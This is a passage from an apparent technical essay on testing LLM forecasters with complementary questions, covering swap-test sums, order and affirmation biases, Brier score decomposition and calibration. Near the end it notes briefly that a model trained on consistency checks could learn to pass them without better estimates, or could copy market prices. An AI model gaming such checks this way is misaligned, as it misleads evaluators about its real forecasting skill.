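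For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off, the mismatch was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word "no" accounted for −0.70, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for −0.21. With reasoning on, the mismatch shrank by 0.70.

Another version replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. This revealed a pull toward the affirmative answer, regardless of its wording or position. The pull was largest in GPT-5.6 Luna, at +0.42, although that model's mismatch on ordinary yes-or-no questions was only −0.08. In ordinary questions, "yes" is always the affirmative answer, so a pull toward the affirmative answer and a pull away from the word "yes" can cancel, as the tilt and the order effect did in the tennis example.

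A forecaster who replies "60%" writes neither "yes" nor "no", so a preference for a word or its position can have little effect. A tendency to affirm could still raise the probability, because the question still asks about one particular event. Huang didn't test forecasts, but found that numerical answers were much more stable. When the models rated the same actions on numerical scales, the spread between equivalent wordings was 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1.

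Huang also found that the mismatch nearly disappeared on dilemmas where the model strongly favored one option and was largest where it favored neither by much. If forecasts follow the same pattern, close contests will show the largest excess.

### How people answer complementary questions

People's probability judgments are often incoherent, so it is natural to ask whether they also fail a side swap. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994. It treats a probability as a comparison between the evidence, or support, for two hypotheses:

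P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Exchanging A and B gives s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), so the two judgments always sum to one. According to the theory, incoherence arises in other cases, typically when people judge several possibilities separately and their probabilities add up to more than one.

However, Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz reported in 1999 that people's judgments of two complementary statements can sum to less than 100%. A small change to the formula allows for this by weighting the alternative differently from the hypothesis in the question. If people give the alternative 10% less weight, two equally supported hypotheses each get 1/1.9, or 52.6%, and the sum is 105%. If they give it more weight, the sum is below 100%. A human comparison on the OptimismBench scenarios would show how far people's answers depart from 100%, but Cho and Koshiyama leave that to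 future work.

### Which name comes first

Evidence on the effect of order comes mainly from models that compare two texts. Researchers often ask a language model which of two summaries is better and record the probability it assigns to each choice. Let p(i over j) be the probability it assigns to summary i being better when i appears first, and p(j over i) the probability it assigns to summary j being better when j appears first. If order made no difference, the two would sum to one. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (Fathullah and Gales, 2025) reports that they do not, and attributes this to the position of the texts. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem.

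The judge chooses between the two texts, which does not single out either one the way "Will A win?" singles out A. The excess should therefore come only from the order of the texts, not from the bias that asking about one side can add.

One remedy is to ask in both orders and average. Fathullah and Gales also offer a cheaper alternative, borrowed from sports statistics. The usual model for paired comparisons, Bradley–Terry, gives each competitor a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in scores. Fathullah and Gales add a "home advantage" parameter Δ for the text that appears first:

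p(i over j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ − Δ)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A negative Δ favors the text shown first. Maximum likelihood estimates Δ and the scores together by choosing the values that best fit all the judgments. Each pair then needs only one query, but the method assumes that order has the same effect on every pair.

This formula also shows why an order effect is hard to see in one-sided contests. When Δ is −0.2, two equally good competitors each get 55% when placed first, for an excess of ten percentage points. If one competitor's score is higher by 3, the two get 96.1% and 5.7% when placed first, and the excess is less than two percentage points. A test made up mostly of contests with heavy favourites could therefore miss an effect that is large in close matches.

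For real contests, Δ would also include any true home advantage unless the prompt specifies a neutral venue. The size of the order effect for real contests is unknown, since judging two summaries is a different task from forecasting a match between two players.

### Random variation

Unlike tilt and order, random variation does not push the sum in a consistent direction. Suppose the only error in each answer is random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The excess then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042. Its average absolute size, the mean of |d|, is about 0.034 if the errors are normally distributed.

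Like the betting measures, |d| drops the sign and can't distinguish this noise from a consistent tilt. A tester should therefore report the mean of d as well as the mean of |d|. Both are needed because excesses of 0.20 and −0.20 would cancel in the mean of d. Adding the earlier tilt of 0.03 to this noise, with A's name still first, gives a mean of 0.060 for d and 0.063 for |d|. The two means almost agree once the tilt is large enough to dominate the noise.

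Repeating each question separates random variation from the other sources. Averaging nine answers to each question cuts the random error from 0.03 to 0.01, and the mean |d| from 0.034 to 0.011. Any excess that remains however many answers are averaged has another cause. Repetition made little difference for GPT-OSS-120B, because its answers rarely changed between runs.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists tiny differences in computer arithmetic and unannounced model updates among the reasons an identical prompt can get a different answer, even at temperature zero. It also advises against testing through a chat website, which may add remembered conversations or a user's custom instructions to the prompt. If a tester asks all the questions about A on Monday and all those about B on Friday, the model may be updated in between, so alternating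 the two is safer.

A high reported consistency does not guarantee a small |d|. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance lay between responses, with the rest between repeated calls. That share is high largely because the forecasts differ so much from one response to another. If the same share applied to match forecasts whose underlying values have a standard deviation of 20 points, the random error would be about 4 points per answer, which by itself gives a mean |d| of 4.5 points.

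Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed the same simulated data several times and reached yes-or-no conclusions. For three of the models, two runs on the same data disagreed 12%, 15% and 20% of the time. A forecasting agent that plans its own research could well vary more than a model that answers a single prompt.

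### Different evidence in the two sessions

The model may find an injury report in one session and miss it in the other, especially if it doesn't always search. Schröder and colleagues found that models used the search tool in anywhere from 48.4% to 100% of forecasts. If a model searched 48.4% of the time, independently in each session, exactly one of the two sessions would include a search about half the time.

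Search results also affect the reasons models give. With search available, betting markets or odds appeared in the models' explanations of their World Cup forecasts 60 percentage points more often, and injuries or line-ups appeared 53 points more often.

Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance without searching, and 40% if it finds a report that A is injured. If it finds the report only in the session about B, it answers 50% for A and 60% for B, and the excess is ten points. If it finds the report only in the session about A, it answers 40% for A and 50% for B, and the excess is minus ten. Over many matches, such differences would raise |d| and leave the mean of d near zero.

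Separate searches could also push the sum of the two probabilities consistently above 1. A model asked about A may search mainly for news of A, and local coverage of a player is often favourable. Each session would then collect evidence for the player named in its question, and both probabilities would be too high. A tilt toward the named event would produce the same excess, but here the cause would be the search and not the wording of the question.

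Freezing the evidence removes both problems. The research stage of *Hindcast* (2026), a system for testing forecasters on past prediction markets, searches a stored archive of Reddit posts up to a cutoff date. A fixed archive makes the same material available in both sessions, but a model may still search it differently each time. In Hindcast's next stage, a separate forecasting prompt receives a written report with evidence for and against every option. A stricter method would be to produce one such report per match and paste it into both prompts. Hindcast's reports also suggest a direction for the probability, which the tester should leave out so that the model has to weigh the evidence itself in each session. Comparing the excess under live search with the excess under the frozen report then shows how much the search contributes.

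The model may process the same evidence differently in each session. Andrews and Sarkar gave every session the same 60 stock returns. Adding a count of the returns in each range made the forecasts more coherent. Telling the model to count them itself and then apply its judgment made the forecasts much less coherent. When asking about a contest from each side, a tester could likewise supply the players' head-to-head record as a count instead of a list of past matches.

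### Counting contests, not answers

Repeating the questions makes the estimated excess for each match more precise, but it does not add matches. Suppose a tester asks about both sides of 32 matches 20 times each, which gives 640 pairs of answers. Suppose also that the true excess varies between matches with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each answer has a random error of 3 points. Treating the 640 pairs as independent gives the mean excess a standard error of about 0.26 points. The correct standard error is about 0.90 points, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 32 matches.

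Resampling by contest handles this correctly. The tester draws 32 matches at random from the original 32, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers about each match together. The tester then computes the mean excess and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval for the mean excess. Schröder and colleagues resampled by match, and Andrews and Sarkar by trading date. Huang resampled by dilemma, so the 1.35 million calls count as at most 18 independent cases in each comparison.

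*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) concludes that models generally favour positive outcomes. Its 1,007 forecasts, made by twelve models on 31 questions, averaged 57%, although only 14 of the questions (45%) resolved yes. The paper's significance test treats the forecasts as 1,007 independent observations. But with only 31 questions, the share that resolves yes has a standard error of about nine points, so a twelve-point gap could easily be chance. The models also never answered the opposite questions, so even a reliable gap could reflect mistaken beliefs about those events rather than a tilt toward whichever outcome a question names.

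## What the sum reveals about calibration

A tester can find an error in the answers p = 0.60 and q = 0.55 before the final begins, because they add up to 1.15 instead of 1. But most of a forecast's error depends on who wins. For the Brier score, a short calculation separates these two parts of the error exactly.

### The Brier score of a pair

Let x be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The question about A has a squared error of (p − x)². The question about B has a squared error of (q − (1 − x))², which is the same as ((1 − q) − x)². The model has in effect given A the probability p in one session and 1 − q in the other. The symmetrised forecast m lies halfway between these two numbers, so each is half the excess away from it:

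p = m + d/2

1 − q = m − d/2

If we substitute these expressions and average the two squared errors, the cross terms cancel:

mean Brier score of the pair = (m − x)² + d²/4

In the tennis example, m is 0.525 and d²/4 is 0.0056. If A wins, the first term is 0.2256 and the total is 0.2313, which is the average of the two earlier scores, 0.16 and 0.3025. If B wins, the first term is 0.2756 and the total is 0.2813, the average of 0.36 and 0.2025.

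A side swap measures only d²/4, which is the same whoever wins. It doesn't measure (m − x)², which is at least 40 times as large in this example. A model that answers 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B has an excess of zero, and so does a model that answers 0.95 and 0.05. But if B wins, the first scores 0.28 and the second 0.90.

The term d²/4 is never larger than (m − x)², because p and 1 − q both lie between 0 and 1, so m must be at least |d|/2 away from 0 and from 1. Incoherence therefore accounts for at most half of a pair's Brier score, and for exactly half only when one of the two answers is completely certain and correct. Its share is usually much smaller. If GPT-4's errors on negations followed the bell curve described earlier, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, d²/4 would average about 0.004, compared with a Brier score of 0.25 for answering 50% to everything.

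Replacing 0.60 and 0.55 with 0.525 and 0.475 lowers the average Brier score by 0.0056 whoever wins. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* proves more generally that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every outcome. For the Brier score, the better forecast in the proof is the coherent one nearest to the original answers, and the identity is Pythagoras' theorem applied to the line p + q = 1. Other scoring rules give different corrected forecasts. With the logarithmic score, the guaranteed improvement over the two questions is the market-maker profit V.

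The theorem's converse is that no other forecast does at least as well as a given coherent forecast in every outcome. Once the two answers sum to one, any change that improves the score if A wins makes it worse if B wins. The swap test therefore can't show how to improve a coherent forecast, and a tester who wants to reduce (m − x)² needs information about the match.

### What a violation proves before the match

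The distance form of the arbitrage measure implies that at least one answer is off by |d|/2 or more, which is 7.5 points in the tennis example. This holds for any reference probability that A wins, such as a bookmaker's estimate or the true chance, because the two errors always add up to d.

The sum of the two answers gives a lower bound on their error, but it doesn't give an upper bound or show which answer is worse. Suppose a model gives A a 60% chance of winning and B a 55% chance. If A's true chance is 60%, the answer about A is right and the answer about B is 15 points too high. If A's true chance is 80%, the answer about A is 20 points too low and the answer about B is 35 points too high. The signed errors add up to 15 points in both cases.

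The stated numbers are wrong, but the cause may be less clear. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that when a model's answers violate the laws of probability, either its underlying beliefs are incoherent, or the method of asking doesn't report them faithfully, or both. They suggest testing the method separately with paraphrases. If the answers hold steady when the wording changes but still violate the laws of probability, the fault more likely lies in the beliefs. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to repair the model, but either fault makes the number unreliable for a user who acts on it.

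For a set of contests, a tester can calculate how far the average forecast will be from the frequency of yes before any match begins. Suppose the tester asks about both sides of 100 matches. Exactly 100 of the 200 questions will resolve yes, whoever wins. The average stated probability is (1 + d̄)/2, where d̄ is the mean excess of the paired sums over 1, so it exceeds the frequency of yes by d̄/2. If the mean excess is 6 points, the average answer is 53%, which is 3 points too high.

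The same reasoning applies to OptimismBench, whose invented scenarios have no outcomes. GPT-5.4's mean excess there was 10 points. If the scenarios had been real, its answers would have been 5 points too high on average, regardless of the outcomes.

The mean excess also limits how well calibrated the model can be. Matta and colleagues measure calibration error as the root mean square of the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by bin size. On a two-sided set, the weighted mean of these gaps is d̄/2. A root mean square is never smaller than the absolute value of the mean, so the calibration error must be at least |d̄|/2. For example, a mean excess of 10 points implies a calibration error of at least 5 points.

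An average bias is much easier to detect this way than from results. With 32 matches and an excess that varies as much as GPT-4's errors on negations, the standard error of d̄/2 is about 1.1 points. If the tester asked about only one side of each match and compared the answers with the results, chance variation in who won would give a standard error of almost 9 points. Asking about both sides removes that variation because exactly half the answers are yes, whoever wins.

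A mean excess of zero shows only that the answers are neither too high nor too low on average. They can still be poorly calibrated, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel.

### Why neither property implies the other

Andrews notes that a model can have either property without the other. Both cases are easy to construct.

Suppose a model gives the favourite 90% and the other player 10% in every match, and the favourites win 60% of the time. Every pair sums to 100%, so the model passes the swap test. But it is poorly calibrated, because the outcomes it gives 90% happen 60% of the time and those it gives 10% happen 40% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. A calibrated model that gave the same favourites 60% would score 0.24.

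A model's forecasts can be calibrated even when its probabilities for the two sides of a match don't sum to 100%. For example, a model might give A a 70% chance of winning and B a 50% chance in each of 100 matches, for a sum of 120%. In each of another 100 matches, it gives A 50% and B 30%, for a sum of 80%. A wins 70 matches in each set, and B wins the rest. The 70% forecasts then come true 70% of the time, and the 30% forecasts 30% of the time. The 50% forecasts come true for B in 30 matches of the first set and for A in 70 of the second, which is 100 times out of 200.

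| Stated probability | Questions | Number resolving yes | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 about A | 70 | 70% |
| 50% | 100 about B and 100 about A | 30 + 70 = 100 | 50% |
| 30% | 100 about B | 30 | 30% |

The model is perfectly calibrated because each probability it states matches how often that outcome occurs. But its two answers sum to 120% in half of the matches and 80% in the rest, so it fails the swap test every time. The sums still average 100%, as they must for any calibrated model when every match is asked about from both sides.

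Averaging the two answers makes this model coherent but worsens its calibration. The symmetrised forecast for A is 60% in both kinds of match, while A wins 70% of the time. The Brier score still improves from 0.23 to 0.22, because averaging lowers it by d²/4, which is 0.01 in every match. Someone who judged averaging by calibration alone would reject it, even though it improves the score of every pair.

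The forecasts in the table are calibrated only when questions that have little in common are pooled. At the 50% level, the answers about B are 20 points too high and those about A are 20 points too low. Matta and colleagues point out that, in general, a forecaster calibrated on a set of questions can be badly miscalibrated on parts of it.

Among the matches where a model gives A a 70% chance of winning and B a 50% chance, the rates at which A and B actually win must sum to 100%. The model's answers sum to 120%, so at least one of them must differ from the actual win rate. An incoherent model is therefore always miscalibrated on some group of questions, and a tester can identify that group without knowing any results.

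Calibration also depends on which side the tester asks about. Suppose home teams win 60% of matches and a model answers 60% to every question. The model is perfectly calibrated if the tester asks only about home teams. If the tester also asks about away teams, each pair of forecasts sums to 120%, and the events forecast at 60% happen half the time.

### Reliability diagrams with both sides

A reliability diagram plots the frequency of an event against its stated probability, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. To judge that variation, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses a band that contains 90% of the curves a calibrated forecaster would produce.

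Coherent answers make the diagram symmetric about its centre if it includes both sides of every contest. Whenever the model gives A 80%, it gives B 20%, and exactly one of them wins. So if 70% of the events at the 80% level happen, 30% of those at the 20% level happen. Each point therefore has a matching point on the other side of 50%, equally far from the diagonal in the opposite direction.

Data Column's *The Right Amount of Wrong* (2024) recorded the win probabilities that ESPN's Football Power Index, a statistical model, gave both teams in every college football game of the 2022 season. It sorted these probabilities into ten bins, which the table below arranges in pairs.

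| Higher bin: stated | Higher bin: won | Lower bin: stated | Lower bin: won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.02% | 96.09% | 2.98% | 3.91% |
| 87.79% | 79.89% | 12.21% | 20.11% |
| 76.08% | 73.48% | 23.83% | 26.40% |
| 65.01% | 63.64% | 34.90% | 36.31% |
| 55.56% | 55.31% | 44.44% | 44.69% |

In each row, the two stated figures sum to within 0.1 points of 100%, and so do the two frequencies, except for one pair that misses by 0.12. Yet teams with an average stated chance of 88% won only 80% of their games, so the index was overconfident about them. The sums would be just as close to 100% if those teams had won 60%, because they follow from coherence and provide no information about overconfidence.

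Prices on the exchange Kalshi have the same symmetry but the opposite bias. When one trader pays 5 cents for Yes, another pays 95 cents for No, so the two prices always sum to a dollar. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, found that buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. If 5-cent contracts lose 60% before fees, they win 2% of the time, and the 95-cent contracts on the other side win 98%. The prices are coherent, but they understate the favourites' chances.

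When a model is incoherent, the gaps between probability and frequency on the two sides no longer cancel. For matches that receive the same pair of answers, the gaps for A and B add up to d. An asymmetric diagram on a two-sided set is therefore a sign of incoherence, which can be detected from the sums alone, without any match results. An incoherent model can still have a symmetric diagram, as with the calibrated but incoherent model above, whose points all lie on the diagonal.

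### One result per contest

A two-sided dataset has two questions for each contest but only one independent outcome, since the result for one side determines the result for the other. If the answers are coherent, the second question adds no information, and treating the two as independent makes standard errors too small by a factor of √2.

Data Column reports that two of its ten bins differed significantly from calibration. They are almost certainly the 88% and 12% bins. The published percentages fit bins of about 179 entries (143 wins out of 179 is 79.89%). At that size, the 88% bin is about three standard errors from calibration, and every other row is within one. The two bins contain the same games described from opposite sides, so the two differences are a single finding.

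The gap between the number of questions and the number of outcomes can be far larger. Bürgi and colleagues start with 156,986 Yes prices and add the matching No prices, for a total of 313,972. These prices come from 46,282 contracts observed on several days, and each contract resolves only once. The contracts cover 12,403 events, and contracts on the same event, such as those on different teams winning the same Super Bowl, are not independent either.

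The remedy is to count each contest once, using the side that a fixed rule selects before the results are in. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026), a study of win probabilities that update during games, uses only the home team's forecast, so each game contributes one forecast at each of 20 points in regulation time. Its uncertainty bands come from a resampling method for data on pairs, because the same team plays in many games.

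Using only home teams can also expose a bias that is much harder to recognise in a two-sided diagram. Suppose a coherent model adds 5 points to every home team's chance. Home teams with true chances of 60% and 40% get 65% and 45%, and a diagram of home teams shows both as 5 points too high. In a two-sided diagram, the model looks overconfident at 65% but underconfident at 55%, its forecast for visitors who win 60% of the time. The bias doesn't change the sums either, because the model takes 5 points from each visitor's chance.

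### Passing the test without skill

Any rule that divides 100% between the contestants passes the swap test. A model could divide the probability in proportion to the number of letters in each player's name, giving 41.7% to a player with a five-letter name and 58.3% to an opponent with a seven-letter name. The split would be the same whichever player the question named, so the excess would always be zero.

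The simplest such rule is to answer 50% every time. Paleka and colleagues note that this passes three of their checks: negation, paraphrasing and expected evidence. It is also perfectly calibrated on a two-sided set, because half of the questions resolve yes by construction. A model can therefore be coherent and calibrated without any information about the contestants. Only a comparison with the rule's Brier score of 0.25 shows whether a model has done better. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, no model beat a constant 50% when forecasting without supplied evidence.

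Extreme answers can also pass some checks trivially. Matta and colleagues asked an open-weight Qwen model factual questions and then asked how likely its answers were to be correct. The model was nearly always close to certain, so it did well on a check that multiplies probabilities, because 1 × 1 = 1, even though its calibration error was 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking whether the probabilities of competing answers summed to one exposed the problem, since the sums differed from one by about 5 on average. A swap test would likewise catch a model that is certain of whichever player the question names, but not one that picks a favourite by any fixed rule and always gives that player 100%.

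A model with web access can copy a market price, which makes its forecasts as coherent, accurate and biased as the market's. Paleka and colleagues warn that this can make comparisons with human forecasters circular. Their example is a question on the site Manifold about whether an AI would win at least bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023, so a model could repeat their estimate.

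A copied price may not be calibrated. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, analysed 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of sports matches and found that the calibration of a contract's price varied with the time left before the contract expired. Two models that copied the price on different days could therefore be equally coherent but differently calibrated. A model that copied a bookmaker's odds without removing the margin would produce probabilities that sum to more than 100%, so a small, steady excess on matches with published odds might be a sign of copying.

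Finally, a model can infer the question about the other side and treat the two alike. This is easiest when it sees both questions, because it then needs only simple arithmetic, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) also points out. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking about an event and its complement in the same query significantly reduced the guaranteed profit.

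Separate sessions prevent the model from subtracting its earlier answer from 100%, but it can still recognise that "Will B win?" has a matching question about the other player. Suppose it always estimates the chance of the player whose name comes first in the alphabet, and subtracts from 100% when the question names the other player. The two answers should then sum to 100%, apart from random variation. This is a sensible way to forecast, and it would remove any tilt toward the named player. But if the model's estimate is 90% when the true chance is 60%, its answers will be 90% and 10%, which sum to 100% although each is off by 30 percentage points. Training a model on consistency checks could teach it this method without improving its estimates, a risk that Paleka and colleagues also raise.

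### Adding the outcomes

To assess calibration, a tester also needs the result of each contest. One result resolves both questions, so the extra data are simple, but the tester needs many contests. The 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup were too few for Schröder and colleagues to distinguish between any two of their seven models after correcting for multiple comparisons. The models' averaged probabilities broadly followed the diagonal of the calibration plot, with deviations in several ranges.

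The following plan uses 400 tennis matches.

1. Choose matches that haven't been played and write a valid pair of questions for each. Search filters don't make past matches safe. In *ForecastGym*, Gemini scored 0.137 and 0.080 when it used date-filtered results from two search services, far better than any model or even the market managed on live evidence.
2. Ask about each player in a separate session, supply the same evidence both times, and store the answers before play begins. At the same time, record a market price for each match with the bookmaker's margin removed.
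3. Before the results arrive, compute the mean excess and the mean of d²/4. Decide how to group the forecasts and what to do with answers of exactly 0 or 100, which can make the logarithmic score infinite.
4. After the matches, compute m once per match and compare it with the results. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration.

The average bias and the effect of incoherence on the Brier score can both be calculated before any match is played. Suppose the excess has a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the mean is 0.4 points, so the mean is clearly above zero, and the answers are 3 points too high on average. The mean of d² is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, so incoherence adds 0.0025 to the Brier score.

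To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that m gives the favourite either 65% or 80%, and that the results are as follows.

| Favourite's m | Matches | Wins expected | Wins observed | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 200 | 130 | 116 | 58% |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 150 | 75% |

The favourites won 24 fewer matches than m implied. If the forecasts were calibrated and the matches independent, the number of wins would have a standard deviation of about 8.8, so the shortfall is 2.7 standard deviations. This is good evidence of overconfidence, and the swap test could not have provided it. Counting the two sides of each match as independent observations would inflate the figure to 3.9.

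By the identity, the Brier score of the 800 original answers is 0.2218, the sum of 0.2193 for the symmetrised forecasts and 0.0025 for incoherence. Miscalibration of m accounts for 0.0037 of the 0.2193, the average of 0.07² and 0.05². Averaging the two answers and then moving the forecasts to 58% and 75% would lower the score on these matches to 0.2156. A market score of 0.205 would still be clearly better, and the remaining difference would have to come from distinguishing strong favourites from weak ones, which neither repair improves.

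The tester should also check the answers that users actually receive, because averaging hides the tilt. In a typical match where m gives the favourite 65%, the model answers 68% when asked about the favourite and 38% when asked about the opponent. The observed frequencies are 58% and 42%, so the answer is 10 points too high for the favourite and 4 points too low for the opponent. For the opponent, the tilt partly offsets the overconfidence. Removing it would lower the opponent's answer to 35%, making it less accurate, even though the pair as a whole would score better.

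To compare a model with the market, the tester can take the difference between their Brier scores in each match. Schröder and colleagues compared models in a similar way, flipping the signs of the match differences at random 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce an average difference as large as the observed one. A model that copies the price will show almost no difference. To test whether a model adds any information to the price, the tester can blend the two forecasts and compare the blend's score with the market's. In *ForecastGym*, even a blend weighted toward the market scored worse than the market alone.

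## Whether more coherent forecasts are more accurate

A model can pass the swap test without knowing anything about the players, so coherence does not guarantee accuracy. The two could still go together in practice, because a model that understands tennis well might both forecast better and contradict itself less. If so, a tester could use today's sums to guess which of several models will have the best Brier score at the end of the season. Comparisons between models give some support to the link between coherence and accuracy. But even if coherent models are usually more accurate, making a particular model more coherent need not improve its forecasts, and most attempts to improve forecasts this way have had disappointing results.

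### Comparing one model with another

Paleka and colleagues built 15 forecasters from their eight models, mostly by running the same model with and without written reasoning. For each check, they correlated the forecasters' average violations with their Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The table gives the results for six of the ten checks, using the market-maker profit V. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass the check.

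| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news | Does 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| Paraphrasing | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
| P(X) + P(Y) = P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) | 0.20 | 0.02 | yes |
| P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y without X) | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
| P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
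| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | no |

Negation is the closest of these checks to swapping the sides of a contest. On questions from forecasting sites, forecasters that did better on it tended to be more accurate, but on news questions those that did better tended to be less accurate.

Paleka and colleagues had at most 14 forecasters left after excluding any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B. They excluded these because a model that is bad at everything would have made the link between coherence and accuracy look stronger than it is. With 14 independent forecasters, the 95% interval is about 0.10 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.60, and about −0.75 to 0.21 for the correlation of −0.36. The real uncertainty is larger, because two forecasters built on the same model are not independent. The negative correlation could easily be due to chance,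 and the positive one could be much weaker than 0.60.

General ability probably explains part of the link between coherence and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and found a correlation of 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The exam results therefore predicted accuracy almost as well as the negation results did on the forecasting-site questions, and much better on the news questions. The conditional checks were better predictors than the exam on both sets. Differences in training data complicate all these comparisons, since a stronger model can have a worse Brier score if its data ended earlier.

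### Why a simple pair may reveal less

A forecaster who always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks but fails the three conditional ones. Suppose the questions are whether A reaches the final, whether A wins the final if A reaches it, and whether A does both. Answers of 50% to the first two imply 25% for the third, but the forecaster answers 50% again. On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails have the three highest correlations with accuracy. On the forecasting-site questions, two of them have the highest correlations, but the correlation for the other is only 0.20. This suggests that a check is a better indicator of accuracy when a cautious, uninformed forecaster can't pass it.

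The choice of measure may also count against well-informed models. V gives more weight to mismatches near 0 and 1, and a model that has more information about a contest can move its forecast further from 50%. An excess of five points gives a V of 0.0025 if the symmetrised forecast is 50%, but about 0.007 if it is 90%. The model at 90% may be much more accurate than the one at 50% and still have almost three times the violation.

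Which of two models is more coherent can depend on the check used. On the news questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did better on negation, with an average V of 0.036 and 43% of pairs failed. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues describe as one of the best reasoning models of its time, averaged 0.08 and failed 52%. But o1-mini did better on the conditional check with three events, averaging 0.04 compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o-mini.

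### A strong correlation on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer link among their 15 models. They ranked the models by guaranteed profit and by Brier score, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order.

The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Profits varied about a hundredfold, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish the two models' Brier scores in only 32 of the 105 pairs. Stock returns leave little room for skill. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would score about 0.205 on the 14 events, near the middle of the models' range.

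When models have about equally little information about the outcomes, incoherence can account for much of the difference between their scores. The 14 events form seven complementary pairs, so the Brier score includes the average of d²/4 over those pairs, where d is the amount by which a pair's two probabilities miss a sum of one. If d were 28 percentage points for every pair, this term would be about 0.02, as large as the whole gap between the best model and the worst. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, may have had errors of this size. Part of the correlation could therefore arise because the Brier score penalizes incoherence directly, even if less coherent models have no less information about stocks.

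Leaked outcomes could also have strengthened the correlation between coherence and accuracy. Several of the models were trained on data from after the start of the test period, and Andrews and Sarkar warn that this may have improved those models' accuracy scores. A model that remembered a stock's return would give answers about it that were coherent as well as accurate. The correlation might be quite different on tennis matches, where models differ more in what they know, if no model could have seen the outcomes.

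### Asking the model to consider the opposite

One easy way to make a model more coherent is to tell it to think about the opposite question. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues told their models to begin each reply by writing the opposite question and then to answer both together. A model asked "Will A fail to win?" should also write "Will A win?", so that it reasons about the same pair of questions whichever one it is asked. The table gives the share of violations above their threshold of 0.2, before and after they changed the prompt.

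| Check | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after | GPT-3.5-turbo, before | GPT-3.5-turbo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 10.9% | 2.9% | 52.6% | 37.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 12.5% | 17.3% | 30.8% | 41.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 51.0% |

The prompt reduced violations on the negation check, which it targeted. GPT-4's large negation violations fell from 19 to 5 out of 175 pairs, although its average violation fell only from 0.10 to 0.06. Its paraphrasing violations rose from 13 to 18 out of 104. That increase alone could be chance, but GPT-3.5-turbo's paraphrasing violations also rose, from 32 to 43. The Bayes' rule check used only 51 sets of questions. Its results moved in opposite directions, and Fluri and colleagues don't consider the change significant.

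Fluri and colleagues had less success with paraphrases. They told the models to rewrite each question in a standard form and answer that version, so that every wording would lead to the same question. GPT-4's rate of large paraphrasing violations rose slightly, to 14.4%. The models did not always produce the same standard form, and the researchers suspect that the instructions also confused them.

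A similar prompt for a side swap would tell the model to write the question about the other player and then give both probabilities. This would probably reduce the excess, but it is unknown whether it would improve the forecasts, because Fluri and colleagues used questions that resolved in 2025 or later and so had no outcomes to compare with the answers.

### Putting related questions together and averaging repeats

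A tester can also supply the related questions instead of asking the model to write them. Putting an event and its complement in one query made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent, as did listing all 14 events together. But when Andrews and Sarkar paired events that merely overlapped or excluded each other, the profit increased significantly. The benefit of adding a second question therefore depended on its logical relationship to the first.

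Removing this model's incoherence could hardly affect its accuracy directly. Its worst complementary pair was off by at most 0.4 points on an average stock-day, so d²/4 was at most 0.000004. For a larger improvement, the joint query would have to change the symmetrised forecasts as well as the sums.

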